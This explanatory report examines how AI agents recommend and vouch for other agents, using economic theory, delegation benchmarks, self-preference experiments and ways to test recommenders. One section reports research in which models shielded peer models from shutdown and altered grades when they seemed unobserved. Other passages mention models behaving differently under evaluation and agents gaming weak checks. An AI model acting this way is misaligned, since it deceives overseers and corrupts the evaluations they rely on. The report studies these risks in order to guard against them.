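# Incentives and Reliability When AI Agents Recommend Other Agents

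## What it means for one AI agent to vouch for another

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It reads files, runs code and calls other services. Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. Like employers and buyers, they often cannot tell who will do the work well, so they ask somebody who might know. Researchers have run few direct experiments on recommendations between AI agents, so most of the relevant evidence comes from economic theory and from studies of people who refer other people.

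A company wants to move 200 reporting scripts from an ageing database to a new one. Its operations agent is the principal, because it is responsible for the job and decides who will do it. A vendor rents out a migration agent, which is a candidate for the job. An agent at a partner firm, which has already been through two such migrations, acts as the recommender by telling the principal to use the vendor's agent. If the recommender also stakes something on the result, such as money or its own reputation, it is vouching for the candidate. The migration succeeds if every report in the new system reproduces the old figures. Some failures will show late, since the script for the quarterly tax report may not run for another three months.

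*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the work, in which somebody has to answer for the outcome. It gives an agent with a task four options: do the task itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, pass it to an outside agent it already trusts, or engage an agent it has never worked with. Recommendations matter most for the last option, but they make accountability harder to assign. If the partner firm's agent had taken on the migration and subcontracted it, it would answer for the vendor's work, because in this framework an agent cannot escape liability by blaming its subcontractor. A recommender, however, takes on no part of the task. The principal deals directly with the candidate, and the recommender faces no consequences for a bad recommendation unless it has staked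 something on it.

### Hidden ability and hidden effort

The principal does not know how able the vendor's agent is at this kind of work, and cannot see how much care it takes once the job has begun. Economists call the problem of hidden ability adverse selection and the problem of hidden effort moral hazard. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply both terms to a supervising agent that delegates subtasks. They argue that monitoring a sub-agent takes substantial resources and reveals too little, even though software leaves logs. A sub-agent has read material that never enters the supervisor's context window (the limited text a model can take in at once), a model's weights do not show what it can do, and an agent's explanation of a decision may leave out what drove it.

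Asking a candidate how skilled it is may not be enough, even if it answers honestly, because it may not know. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a gig market for language-model agents in which no participant, including the workers, directly observes true skill. The platform awards jobs based on price and a public reputation score.

"Care" needs a definition when the worker is a program, and Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, supply a workable one. The candidate privately chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to spend (tokens are the word fragments that models process and that providers charge for). The principal sees only the quality of the output. A careless migration agent, on this definition, sends the awkward scripts to a cheap model and stops before it has rerun the old reports for comparison.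 Quality rises with the number of tokens x and levels off at the model's ceiling M:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here k sets how quickly quality levels off. The candidate receives a share α of the output's value and pays c per token, so it stops when another token would cost more than it earns. At that point quality is M(1 − τ/α), where τ = c/(Mk). If its share is τ or less, the candidate spends nothing. If τ is 0.1, a candidate on a 20% share delivers half of its model's maximum quality, and one on a 50% share delivers 80%. The principal does best by offering a share of √τ, about 32%, which yields 68% of the maximum, so some slack is normal even under a sensible contract. These results are theoretical, though Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and simple learning algorithms in their simulations settled close to the predicted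 contracts.

Experiments show that current models also hold back, though unevenly. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models play a game in which an agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee k to uncover a fact that keeps another agent from an unsafe choice. In one version, scripted partners guarantee that checking leads to team success, worth 1 in total, so checking leaves the agent better off only if its share of that reward exceeds 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below that threshold and always checked when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 14.8% of the time just below and 100% just above. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking left it worse off, but in a version without scripted partners, its checking fell from 55.6% to 5.6% as the fee rose from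 zero to 0.15. A recommender that has seen an agent work carefully under one pay arrangement has therefore learned less than it may think about how that agent will work under another.

A recommender can help with both problems. Screening is the benefit of picking a better candidate. Shaping is the benefit of the recommender making the chosen candidate perform better afterwards, through help, monitoring or pressure. The partner firm's agent screens when it steers the principal away from a vendor whose last migration garbled the dates. It shapes when it shares its notes about the new database or reviews the first ten scripts. Screening mostly addresses hidden ability and shaping mostly addresses hidden effort, but each can also help with the other problem. A recommender can screen for candidates that keep checking even when it isn't in their interest, and good notes can make a candidate more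 capable.

### How much a recommendation is worth

Suppose 60% of candidate agents are strong and succeed at a migration 90% of the time, while the other 40% are weak and succeed 50% of the time. A principal that picks at random can expect success in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of cases.

Now suppose the recommender forms a private judgement of each candidate, favourable or unfavourable, and is right 80% of the time about strong and weak candidates alike. Out of 100 candidates it approves 48 of the 60 strong ones and, by mistake, 8 of the 40 weak ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an approved candidate is strong:

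P(strong | favourable) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%

The chance of success after a favourable judgement is then 0.857 × 0.9 + 0.143 × 0.5, or 84%. The 44 candidates that the recommender turns down include 12 strong ones and 32 weak ones, and the same calculation gives them a 61% chance of success.

| What the principal knows | Chance the candidate is strong | Chance of success |
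|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 74% |
| Judgement is favourable | 86% | 84% |
| Judgement is unfavourable | 27% | 61% |

A perfect judge would raise the principal's chance of success to 90%, sixteen points above a random pick, and this fairly good one raises it by about ten. If a successful migration is worth V to the principal, the favourable judgement is therefore worth roughly V/10. The whole gain comes from screening, because the recommender has changed only the mix of strong and weak candidates. Shaping would change the candidates' own success rates, which are 90% for strong ones and 50% for weak ones.

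Whether 84% is good enough depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public record of an agent's performance, from trust, a private threshold that a delegator sets for each task. The same delegator might accept 84% for internal dashboards but not for the tax report.

### Recommendation or test

The principal could also skip the recommender and give each candidate a trial script. What counts under Bayes' rule is how much more often a strong candidate produces the evidence than a weak one does. For a favourable judgement that ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. For one passed trial it is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, if the trial is as hard as the real job. Two independent passes give 3.24 and three give 5.8, so a good word from this recommender is worth somewhere between two and three passed trials. A principal that insists on two passes in a row reaches 83%, and for every candidate it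 accepts it will have run about three trials on average, counting those spent on candidates that failed. (A failed trial is a different matter. It counts against a candidate by a factor of 5, slightly more than an unfavourable judgement does.)

The choice therefore depends largely on how much time and expertise a trial takes. If the candidate can convert one script in minutes and the principal can compare the new report with the old one automatically, three trials take little effort and the principal need not rely on anybody's word. With 200 scripts to convert, the trials are also a small part of the job. If a fair trial means waiting for the end of the quarter, or if judging the output takes expertise that the principal lacks, the principal does better to rely on the recommendation, provided the 80% is accurate. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that a delegator can delegate without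 trust when it can check results mechanically, as with formal proofs, while open-ended research calls for a trusted agent or costly oversight. They also describe a complexity floor, below which tasks are so short, routine and low-stakes that finding, contracting and checking another agent costs more than the task is worth, and an agent does better to do the work itself.

Language models in controlled settings have detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, according to work cited by Tomašev and colleagues. A trial may therefore show what a candidate can do without showing what it will do when nobody is checking, and more trials do not fix this. A recommender that has seen the candidate do real jobs has a different kind of evidence, which the principal cannot easily produce itself.

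### Where agents choose other agents today

The most common setting is orchestration, in which one model plans the work and assigns the pieces. In *DecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, the orchestrator calls a named peer from a pool of eleven and gives it a subtask and a budget. The peer sees none of the earlier context. One common failure in *SwarmBench* (2026) is that the orchestrator picks a helper without regard to its model card, the written description of what a model is for. In a design from *From Intent to Execution* (2026), a separate "agent recommender" makes the choice. It shortlists agents whose registry entries match the subtask, then re-ranks the shortlist. Software can generate those entries from the vendor's own documentation.

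Registries are catalogues in which agents look one another up. AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry, a private catalogue of an organisation's agents and tools, generally available on 31 August. Under A2A, a protocol from Google that agents use to find and message each other, each agent publishes a card, and clients can search a registry of cards by skill, tag or provider, according to A2A's *agent discovery* page. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation tells developers that a routing agent reads the skills on a card when deciding whether to send work, and that the examples given there are "closer to product copy than to documentation". Some registries are designed to offer more than an agent's description of itself. The NANDA Index, one of five approaches compared in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), is meant to hold verifiable facts about capabilities. *Can Trustless Agents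 Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the ERC-8004 registries, public blockchain records that collect ratings from clients. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries will scale and prefer open markets where delegators post tasks and agents bid for them.

Vouching services come closest to the case of the partner firm's agent. *How AI Agents Build Trust* (The Nexus Guard) describes AIP, a service in which one agent signs a public, revocable statement of trust in another; 11 agents had registered when the post appeared. Percival Labs' *Vouch* adds community staking and public trust scores. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal would let an agent endorse others or refuse to rely on them, and would have a coordinator admit only agents connected to its gatekeeper by a chain of endorsements. *Agent Referral and Escrow Framework (AREF)* (Stone, 2026) outlines a draft system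 for paying commissions on referrals. Agents already routinely choose other agents, but largely from the sellers' own descriptions. Recommendations with something at stake exist mainly as drafts and new projects.

### Four ways a recommendation fails

The simplest reason a recommendation can fail is the recommender's ignorance. A recommender whose judgements are right only half the time leaves the principal at 74%, no better off than if it had chosen an agent at random. Tomašev and colleagues point out that even an agent that has a capability may not know enough to judge whether other agents have it, and they suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before it delegates.

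A recommender that judges well but has bad incentives produces the same 74%. If it is paid a fee for every introduction, it earns the most by recommending all 100 candidates, so the principal gains nothing from its 80% accuracy.

Collusion is coordination between a recommender and a candidate, or among recommenders, at the principal's expense. It can leave the principal worse off than having no recommendation. If weak candidates pay for praise and strong ones see no need to, the principal ends up with a weak candidate every time, and half its migrations succeed.

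Shared error arises when the principal asks a second recommender and both misjudge the same candidates, perhaps because both run on the same underlying model. If their mistakes coincide completely, a second favourable opinion leaves the chance of success at 84%, even though it looks like confirmation. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale, where many agents depend on a few foundation models and fail together.

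The principal sees the same thing in each case, a recommended candidate that did the job badly. It would also see this about 16 times in 100 with an honest, independent and well-informed recommender.

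## Test what a recommender knows and whom it favours

A principal can learn little about a recommender from one botched migration by a vendor it recommended, and far more by asking it beforehand about candidates whose quality the principal already knows. The first thing to test is knowledge, because no payment can elicit knowledge the recommender lacks. The second is favouritism, because a recommender that can tell strong candidates from weak ones may still prefer those that share its name or history. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from experiments on language models, in tasks that only resemble recommending.

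### How often models pick the best helper

*DecisionBench*, in which an orchestrator can call on ten peers, comes closest to measuring what one model knows about others. Its tasks come from three existing benchmarks: GAIA (questions that require searching and calculating), τ-bench (customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer) and the multi-turn part of BFCL (chains of function calls). The researchers used a fifth of the tasks to profile the models. Eleven models from seven vendors then each took a turn as orchestrator on the remaining tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 task instances.

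The researchers scored each choice of helper by whether the orchestrator picked the peer with the best record on the relevant skill. A rule-based program labels each step of a model's work with one of seven skills, such as numerical computation or information retrieval, using simple features like the name of the tool in use. The profiling tasks then give every model a pass rate for each skill. Whenever an orchestrator calls a peer, the program finds the most frequent skill in the task so far and checks whether that peer has the highest pass rate on it. Choosing at random would pick the top peer about 10% of the time.

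| What the orchestrator had | Delegations scored | Best peer picked |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Performance statistics on demand | 122 | 29.5% |
| Performance statistics loaded in advance | 250 | 20.8% |
| Model-written summaries loaded in advance | 233 | 15.5% |
| Curated rubric loaded in advance | 227 | 7.5% |

With names alone, the models did little better than chance. They did even worse with the curated rubric, which one curator compiled from vendors' model cards and public leaderboards, roughly the material that agent registries hold today. The statistics came from recorded runs. For example, the profile of Claude Opus 4.7 listed 27 passes in 34 attempts at numerical computation and 12 in 22 at handling long inputs. Two models outside the pool, Grok-4 and Llama-4-Maverick, wrote the summaries after reading the same runs. They agreed only moderately about what each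 model was good at (their rankings of its skills correlated at 0.54 on average). A principal assessing a recommender should therefore ask early on what record of past work it can consult.

The doubling from names only to on-demand statistics may not be due to the statistics alone, because the on-demand prompt also told orchestrators to delegate when a peer had a materially higher pass rate, and the names-only prompt did not. Orchestrators with the statistics also delegated much less. They picked the best peer in about 36 of 122 scored calls, compared with 48 of 339 with names only, so they made fewer good choices in total but also far fewer poor ones. The researchers also conclude that information works better on demand than in advance. That may be right, but the samples are small, and the nine-point gap between the two ways of delivering the same statistics could be chance.

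The standard is also noisy, since Claude Opus 4.7's 82% pass rate on following a company's policies comes from 9 passes in 11 attempts. An orchestrator that chose a peer of practically equal skill would still be marked wrong, so the 29.5% probably understates how often the choice was good enough.

Orchestrators differ widely, which averages obscure. On GAIA, on-demand statistics raised Gemini 3 Flash's share of best picks from 11% to 33% and its task score from 40.6% to 57.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on GAIA in all four conditions that offered information about peers than without it. Some models evidently make poor use of good information about peers, and a principal can find out whether its chosen model does so only by testing it.

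### Why better choices did not produce better work

Average task quality hardly changed. On GAIA it was 40.7% with names only and 40.8% with statistics on demand, and across all tasks no condition differed from names-only by more than about one percentage point. This was mainly because orchestrators seldom delegated. With on-demand statistics, they made 0.19 calls per task on GAIA, 0.06 on BFCL and almost none on τ-bench, where they followed the airline's or shop's written policy.

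Suppose calling the right peer raises the chance of completing a task by 20 percentage points, and better information makes the right call 15 percentage points more likely. At 0.2 calls per task, the completion rate rises by 0.2 × 0.15 × 20, or 0.6 of a point. The margin of error on this comparison was about ±1.5 points, so the study could not have detected such a gain.

Choosing well matters more to a principal that delegates a whole migration than to an orchestrator that delegates only occasional subtasks. To estimate how much more, the researchers calculated what would happen if orchestrators gave each entire task to the peer ranked highest for the task's main skill. Quality would rise by 27 points on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL.

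This ceiling assumes that the orchestrator always identifies the skill correctly, that the peer does as well on new tasks as on the profiling tasks, that no context is lost in the handover and that coordination adds no overhead. If the peer reaches only 70% of its profiled pass rate, the gains shrink to 15, 6 and 19 points. Luck also inflates the estimate, because the top peer in a ranking based on a few dozen attempts has probably been lucky.

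DecisionBench measures delegation rather than advice to a third party. An orchestrator picks a helper for its own task and gains nothing by picking badly, whereas a recommender may know which agent is best and still name another. On the other hand, the orchestrators knew their peers only by name or from a profile, while the partner firm's agent has its own record of the vendor's agent from watching it through two migrations.

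A recommender with no record of the candidates' past work might ask them how likely they are to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, given a description of the task, is a comparatively unreliable guide to its success. In that study, performance also varied widely between prediction tasks on the same dataset, so a principal that wants advice about migrations should test the recommender on migrations.

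An outsider with the candidate's record can predict the candidate's behaviour better than the candidate can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their own behaviour in test scenarios correlated with what they did at 0.04 when they had only an abstract description, and at 0.19 when they also had their own measured history. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same history. That correlation is still weak, but it suggests that any useful information is in the record, which a recommender can read as well as anyone.

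### Favouring a name

DecisionBench also recorded how often orchestrators called a peer from their own vendor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each had two models in the pool, so an orchestrator from one of these vendors shared its vendor with one of its ten peers. If it chose peers at random, it would make 10% of its calls to that peer.

| Orchestrator | Calls to sibling, relative to chance | Sample size |
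|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.65 times | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.85 times | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.53 times | 594 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.48 times | 594 |

Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called its sibling only 0.70 times as often as expected by chance. Some of these ratios are based on only a few calls. GPT-5.5 called GPT-5.4 about 19 times, compared with 5 expected by chance, so luck is an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called its sibling 5 times in 27, but chance alone would produce 5 or more about one time in eight.

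Chance is also the wrong baseline for measuring bias, because it ignores differences in quality. In the names-only condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% on GAIA and Gemini 3 Flash scored 41%, so quality alone would justify Flash calling Pro often and Pro rarely calling Flash. A fair test of favouritism has to hold quality fixed and change only the name.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries, that tested whether eight models favour themselves. Most of the experiments used a word-association task, in which the model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, with a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and writes one of the names after each word. On their public chat sites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own name between 87% and 98% of the time. GPT-4o's preference disappeared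 when it was queried through OpenAI's API, where it favoured its own name 51% of the time against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

The difference probably arose because the chat site's background instructions identify the model as ChatGPT and the programming interface does not, so the researchers added the missing line. They found that GPT-4o favoured whichever identity the prompt gave it, even a false one. Its answers favoured GPT over Gemini 94% of the time when it was told it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% of the time when it was told it was Gemini.

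The same thing happened, more weakly, in judgements closer to a recommendation. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job applicant who praised one model and dismissed another, security software that ran on one model or the other, and a medical chatbot. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a GPT-based chatbot 4.77 out of 7 for safety and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Across all versions, the ratings favoured the option tied to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time. They then reran half the versions with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and the rate was 64.9%.

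These gaps are often less than a quarter of a point, so they would mostly matter when two candidates have similar scores. GPT-4o favoured the option matching its assigned identity in all twelve comparisons, and Gemini did so in eight. Both models are now at least a generation old. But the experiments show that telling a recommender to be fair is a poor safeguard, and that whoever writes its prompt can shift its preferences with one line.

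*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) examines how labelling agents by model family affects their behaviour in groups. The researchers put nine to twenty-five agents from up to five open-weight model families into games that required only a common decision, such as electing a leader. Nothing rewarded an agent for siding with its own family. The researchers measured how far the groups split along family lines with a score that is near 0 when agreement is unrelated to family and 1 when the two coincide. The score was between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels and between 0.24 and 0.76 with true labels.

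The researchers then shuffled the labels so that every agent appeared under the wrong family, and the groups split mainly along the false labels. Colour labels such as teal and maroon had the same effect as family names. Similar writing styles explained little of this. The splits also made agreement harder. Labelled groups reached a decision 81% of the time, compared with 96% for unlabelled groups. In a version with science questions, which had correct answers, labelled groups succeeded about a tenth less often. These were consensus games among open-weight models, and no agent was recommending another for a job. Shuffling labels would still be useful in tests of recommenders, because it separates the effect of a name from the effect of the model behind it.

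A label should matter less once the recommender can see how well each candidate performs. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested this with predictors of known accuracy in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm at each of 27 tasks, from 1 to 100. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

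For six of the tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions each from a human and an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on the better predictor. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a sound bettor would have chosen the human half the time. The models instead tended to bet on the algorithm (70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance), and many did so even when it was the weaker predictor.

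The ratings and the bets thus showed opposite biases. A recommender's stated trust in a candidate is a poor guide to what it will choose, so a test should ask for choices. Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models. These models bet on the better predictor more reliably, and their remaining bias towards algorithms was borderline. Their ratings had moved close to neutral and more often put the algorithm ahead. Findings about a particular model's biases evidently go out of date within a year or two.

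### Inflated assessments without payment

Models sometimes overpraise a candidate even without a side payment. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models acted to protect another model from shutdown although nobody had instructed them to, and did so more when the other model had been cooperative. One way they did this was by altering grades. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded a peer accurately when they appeared to assume that humans were watching, and adjusted the scores when they did not. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting peers.

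Not every model behaves like this. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models on shutdown decisions and found three patterns, one of them full compliance. The behaviour also may not be favouritism towards AI. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, confirmed the basic effect and the influence of past collaboration, but found no significant difference in how models treated an AI agent facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal. Leniency towards anyone with a lot to lose would fit that result at least as well as loyalty to other AIs.

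For the company with the 200 scripts, the partner firm's agent is worth asking because it has worked with the vendor's agent, but a good working history also made models more protective. Losing a contract is much milder than being shut down, so the effect may be weak or absent here. Even so, the company loses nothing by not mentioning in its request what will happen to the vendor's agent if the assessment is poor.

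### A test with known candidates

The company can test the partner firm's agent on forty candidates, twenty strong and twenty weak. It can tell which are which by running each one on twenty old scripts whose correct output it has on file. A strong agent converts about 18 of them and a weak one about 10, and a cut-off at 15 sorts the two kinds correctly about 98% of the time. If weak agents are scarce, the company can make some by running a good agent on a cheaper model or with a small token budget. This takes 800 conversions, which is reasonable only if software compares the outputs. Where checking takes a lot of work, the company will have to use fewer candidates and accept a rougher answer.

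It then writes a short file on each candidate, with its results on a few other scripts and its error logs, replaces the names with neutral codes, and asks the recommender which candidates it would hire. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) takes the same precaution when models rank one another's answers, showing each evaluator all the answers, including its own, anonymised and in random order. Every candidate should get a separate code, because even a shared colour was enough to split the groups in Del Giudice and colleagues' games. The request should also look like ordinary business, because some models grade differently when they seem to assume they are being watched.

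A sensible pass mark is 27 of the forty verdicts, because a recommender that guesses will reach it about 2% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time will reach it about 98% of the time. The company should also compare the result with a crude rule. If each file contains three trial results, "hire whoever passed all three" is right about 80% of the time in this test. A recommender that does no better adds nothing to the file, because the company could apply the rule itself.

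Hiding the names also prevents the recommender from using what it has learned from working with a candidate. The company can test that knowledge separately by giving the recommender only the true names of agents that it has worked with and that the company has measured. If the knowledge is real, the recommender will approve the strong agents and reject the weak ones. If it approves both strong and weak agents from one vendor, that looks more like favouritism.

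To measure favouritism directly, the company sends the same forty files twice more, in fresh sessions. In one round it labels every candidate as built on the recommender's own model family, and in the other as built on a rival's. The evidence is identical, so any consistent difference comes from the label. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) audits AI graders on the same principle. It compares ratings of the same answer with and without other agents' responses in view, and treats a judge's general generosity separately from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The results for the partner firm's agent might look like this, with the last column assuming, as before, that 60% of candidates on the market are strong:

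| Label on the file | Strong approved (of 20) | Weak approved (of 20) | Correct verdicts (of 40) | Chance of success after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral code | 16 | 4 | 32 | 84% |
| Recommender's own family | 18 | 8 | 30 | 81% |
| Rival family | 14 | 2 | 32 | 87% |

The number of correct verdicts barely changes with the label, so a single accuracy score would miss the problem. But approvals rise from 16 under the rival's label to 26 under the recommender's own. Suppose those ten extra approvals are the only verdicts that change. If the label made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all ten would go the same way in about one test in 500.

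This favouritism does the most damage when the company must choose between two candidates. With neutral codes, the recommender approves a weak candidate and rejects a strong one in 4% of such pairs (0.2 × 0.2). This rises to 12% (0.4 × 0.3) when the weak candidate carries the recommender's family name and the strong one carries a rival's.

A recommender with this profile is still worth using. The company can remove the names from the files it sends. If it needs the recommender's first-hand experience, it can keep the names and read approval of a same-family candidate as 81% rather than 84%. Neither remedy works for an ignorant recommender, which is another reason to score accuracy and favouritism separately.

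Each result should also state what it covers and when to repeat the test, as *Position* (2026) proposes for all evaluation results. The company should rerun the test whenever the partner firm moves its agent to a new model, and should rely on the scores only for migrations. It should keep the verdict on each candidate as well as the totals, because it will need the verdicts to check whether a second recommender makes the same mistakes.

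## Measure how the recommended agent performs

Testing a recommender on known candidates shows how well it judges them before anyone relies on it. Once it recommends agents for real jobs, the principal will want to base the recommender's pay or reputation on how those agents perform. How well this works depends on how accurately their performance is measured. Some evidence on measurement comes from studies of code review and failed runs, which look at AI agents directly, but the best evidence on the evaluator's own incentives comes from human auditors.

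### Decide in advance what counts as success

The company with the 200 scripts can use software to check whether the new reports reproduce the old figures, but the figures can match even if the scripts run too slowly or no one can maintain them.

The gap between passing a test and producing acceptable work can be large. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines a benchmark that asks agents to fix real problems in open-source software and counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. METR found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR cautions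 that the result does not show a basic limit on what agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

The company therefore has to decide whether to score the first delivery or the corrected one, and it can record both. The company cares whether the finished migration passes after any corrections the contract allows. The share of scripts that are correct at first delivery is a better measure of the candidate's skill, and it draws on 200 results instead of one.

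An evaluation should count severe failures separately. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks whose effects can be undone from those whose effects cannot, such as deleting a database. A candidate that deletes the old tax records does more harm than one that garbles ten dashboards, and its average score would understate that harm. They also propose that a delegator hand over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keep splitting the task until it can verify each piece. A delegator could not verify "modernise our reporting" this precisely, but it could check 200 scripts against their known outputs.

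The measurement period matters because some scripts rarely run. If the company measures for only 30 days, it will count a broken quarterly tax script as a success. Measuring for a full quarter would catch the failure, but by then somebody may have edited the script or changed the database, and the recommender will have waited three months for any bonus. The choice of period matters even more if a timer releases the money automatically. The company can avoid most of the wait by running the new tax script on the last four quarters' data and comparing the results with the figures it filed. If it can't run this test, it should mark the result as pending rather than successful. It should also count every referral from the day the job starts, so that a vendor can't hide failures by cancelling jobs that are going badly.

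### Tie the result to a task type and a version

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system for markets in which agents sell software work. It argues that existing systems fail for three reasons: agents can optimise for the evaluation instead of doing the job well, competence at one type of task does not reliably transfer to another, and some checks are far more rigorous than others. The proposed system would store each result with the task, how the result was checked and how strong that check is, with expert adversarial review rated strongest. It would keep a separate "reputation card" for each type of work.

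In their illustration, one agent has a 92% success rate on 500 debugging tasks, checked by automated tests. Another has an 85% success rate on 30 security audits, reviewed by experts. Based on a single overall score, a new security audit would probably go to the first agent, but based on the cards it would go to the second. The second seems like the right choice, though 85% on 30 audits is compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 94%. Using separate cards makes the evidence for each decision more relevant but reduces the amount available.

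Chishti and colleagues propose this framework but report no experiment. The agents in their illustration are hypothetical, and they list measuring the strength of a check as an open problem. The uneven skill profiles in DecisionBench give some support to the claim about transfer.

If the vendor's agent has information that the company checks a migration only by comparing column totals, it can optimise for that check and pass by making the totals match. Chishti and colleagues recommend generating new evaluation tasks as needed, since agents can overfit to known ones. The company can similarly wait until the scripts arrive to choose which dates and columns to compare.

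Jobs vary in difficulty even within one task type, so a recommender could protect its record by making referrals only for easy ones. In the simulated gig market of Chiu and colleagues, the platform corrects for difficulty when it updates reputations. It uses a baseline for each task, calculated from recent scores on that task, excluding the current round. By such a standard, an agent that scores 70% on migrations where the average is 50% does better than one that scores 85% where the average is 90%. The correction works less well if only strong agents attempt the hard tasks, because they raise the baseline.

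The record also has to specify which version of the agent the recommender vouched for. A vendor can keep the product name but replace the underlying model, the prompt, the tools or the token budget, and any of these changes may change the success rate, so a referral should list all four. If the vendor changes one of them before the job, the recommender should be able to renew or withdraw its recommendation. Without a renewal, the result should not count for or against the recommender.

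Past results become less informative after such a change, but the company doesn't have to discard them all. It can run each new version through the same twenty-script test that sorted strong agents from weak ones, with a pass mark of 15. An agent whose success rate has dropped from 90% to 80% will fail the test only about 20% of the time, so the test usually misses a decline of that size, though it will catch a collapse.

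### Find out what caused a failure

A failed migration may be the candidate's fault, but the company may also have given poor instructions, a tool may have broken or the job may have been unusually hard. Tomašev and colleagues list outside events that can disrupt a task, including a changed specification, a third-party outage and lost access to a dataset. They also warn that when nobody can see how an agent worked, it is hard to tell incompetence from malice.

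Researchers have tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure from an agent system's logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the step where things went wrong 14.2% of the time. Those logs contained each agent's outputs but not its inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded the full inputs, outputs and system descriptions for 220 failed runs. The model looking for the cause also had the correct answer to the task.

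| What the investigating model had | Found the responsible component | Found the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

Full records help a lot, so the company should make them a condition of the contract. Even with full records and the correct answer, the model identifies the wrong component about a third of the time. With full records but without the correct answer, it identifies the right component only 59% of the time and the right step 26% of the time. If two of a recommender's referrals fail, the chance that the model traces both failures to the right components is only about 43%, even when it has the correct answers.

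Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies, but long jobs are especially difficult. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Zhang and colleagues' logs, accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure averages around 15% for runs of ten steps and drops to nearly zero for runs approaching a hundred. The paper's method maps which steps depend on which, then estimates how correcting each one would change the outcome. It improves accuracy at finding the step by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods.

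People also disagree about which component or step is to blame for a failure. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the failures independently, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "responsible" means. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest action that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later component if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Suppose the vendor's agent misreads a date format and the company's own review agent, which is supposed to check dates, approves the script. The vendor's agent is responsible under the first definition, and the review agent is responsible under the second.

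The second definition is useful for repairing a system, but it could hide a candidate's mistake, which the company needs to know about to judge the recommendation. The candidate made the mistake whether or not someone else should have caught it, so the company should record the candidate's errors separately from the cause of the final failure.

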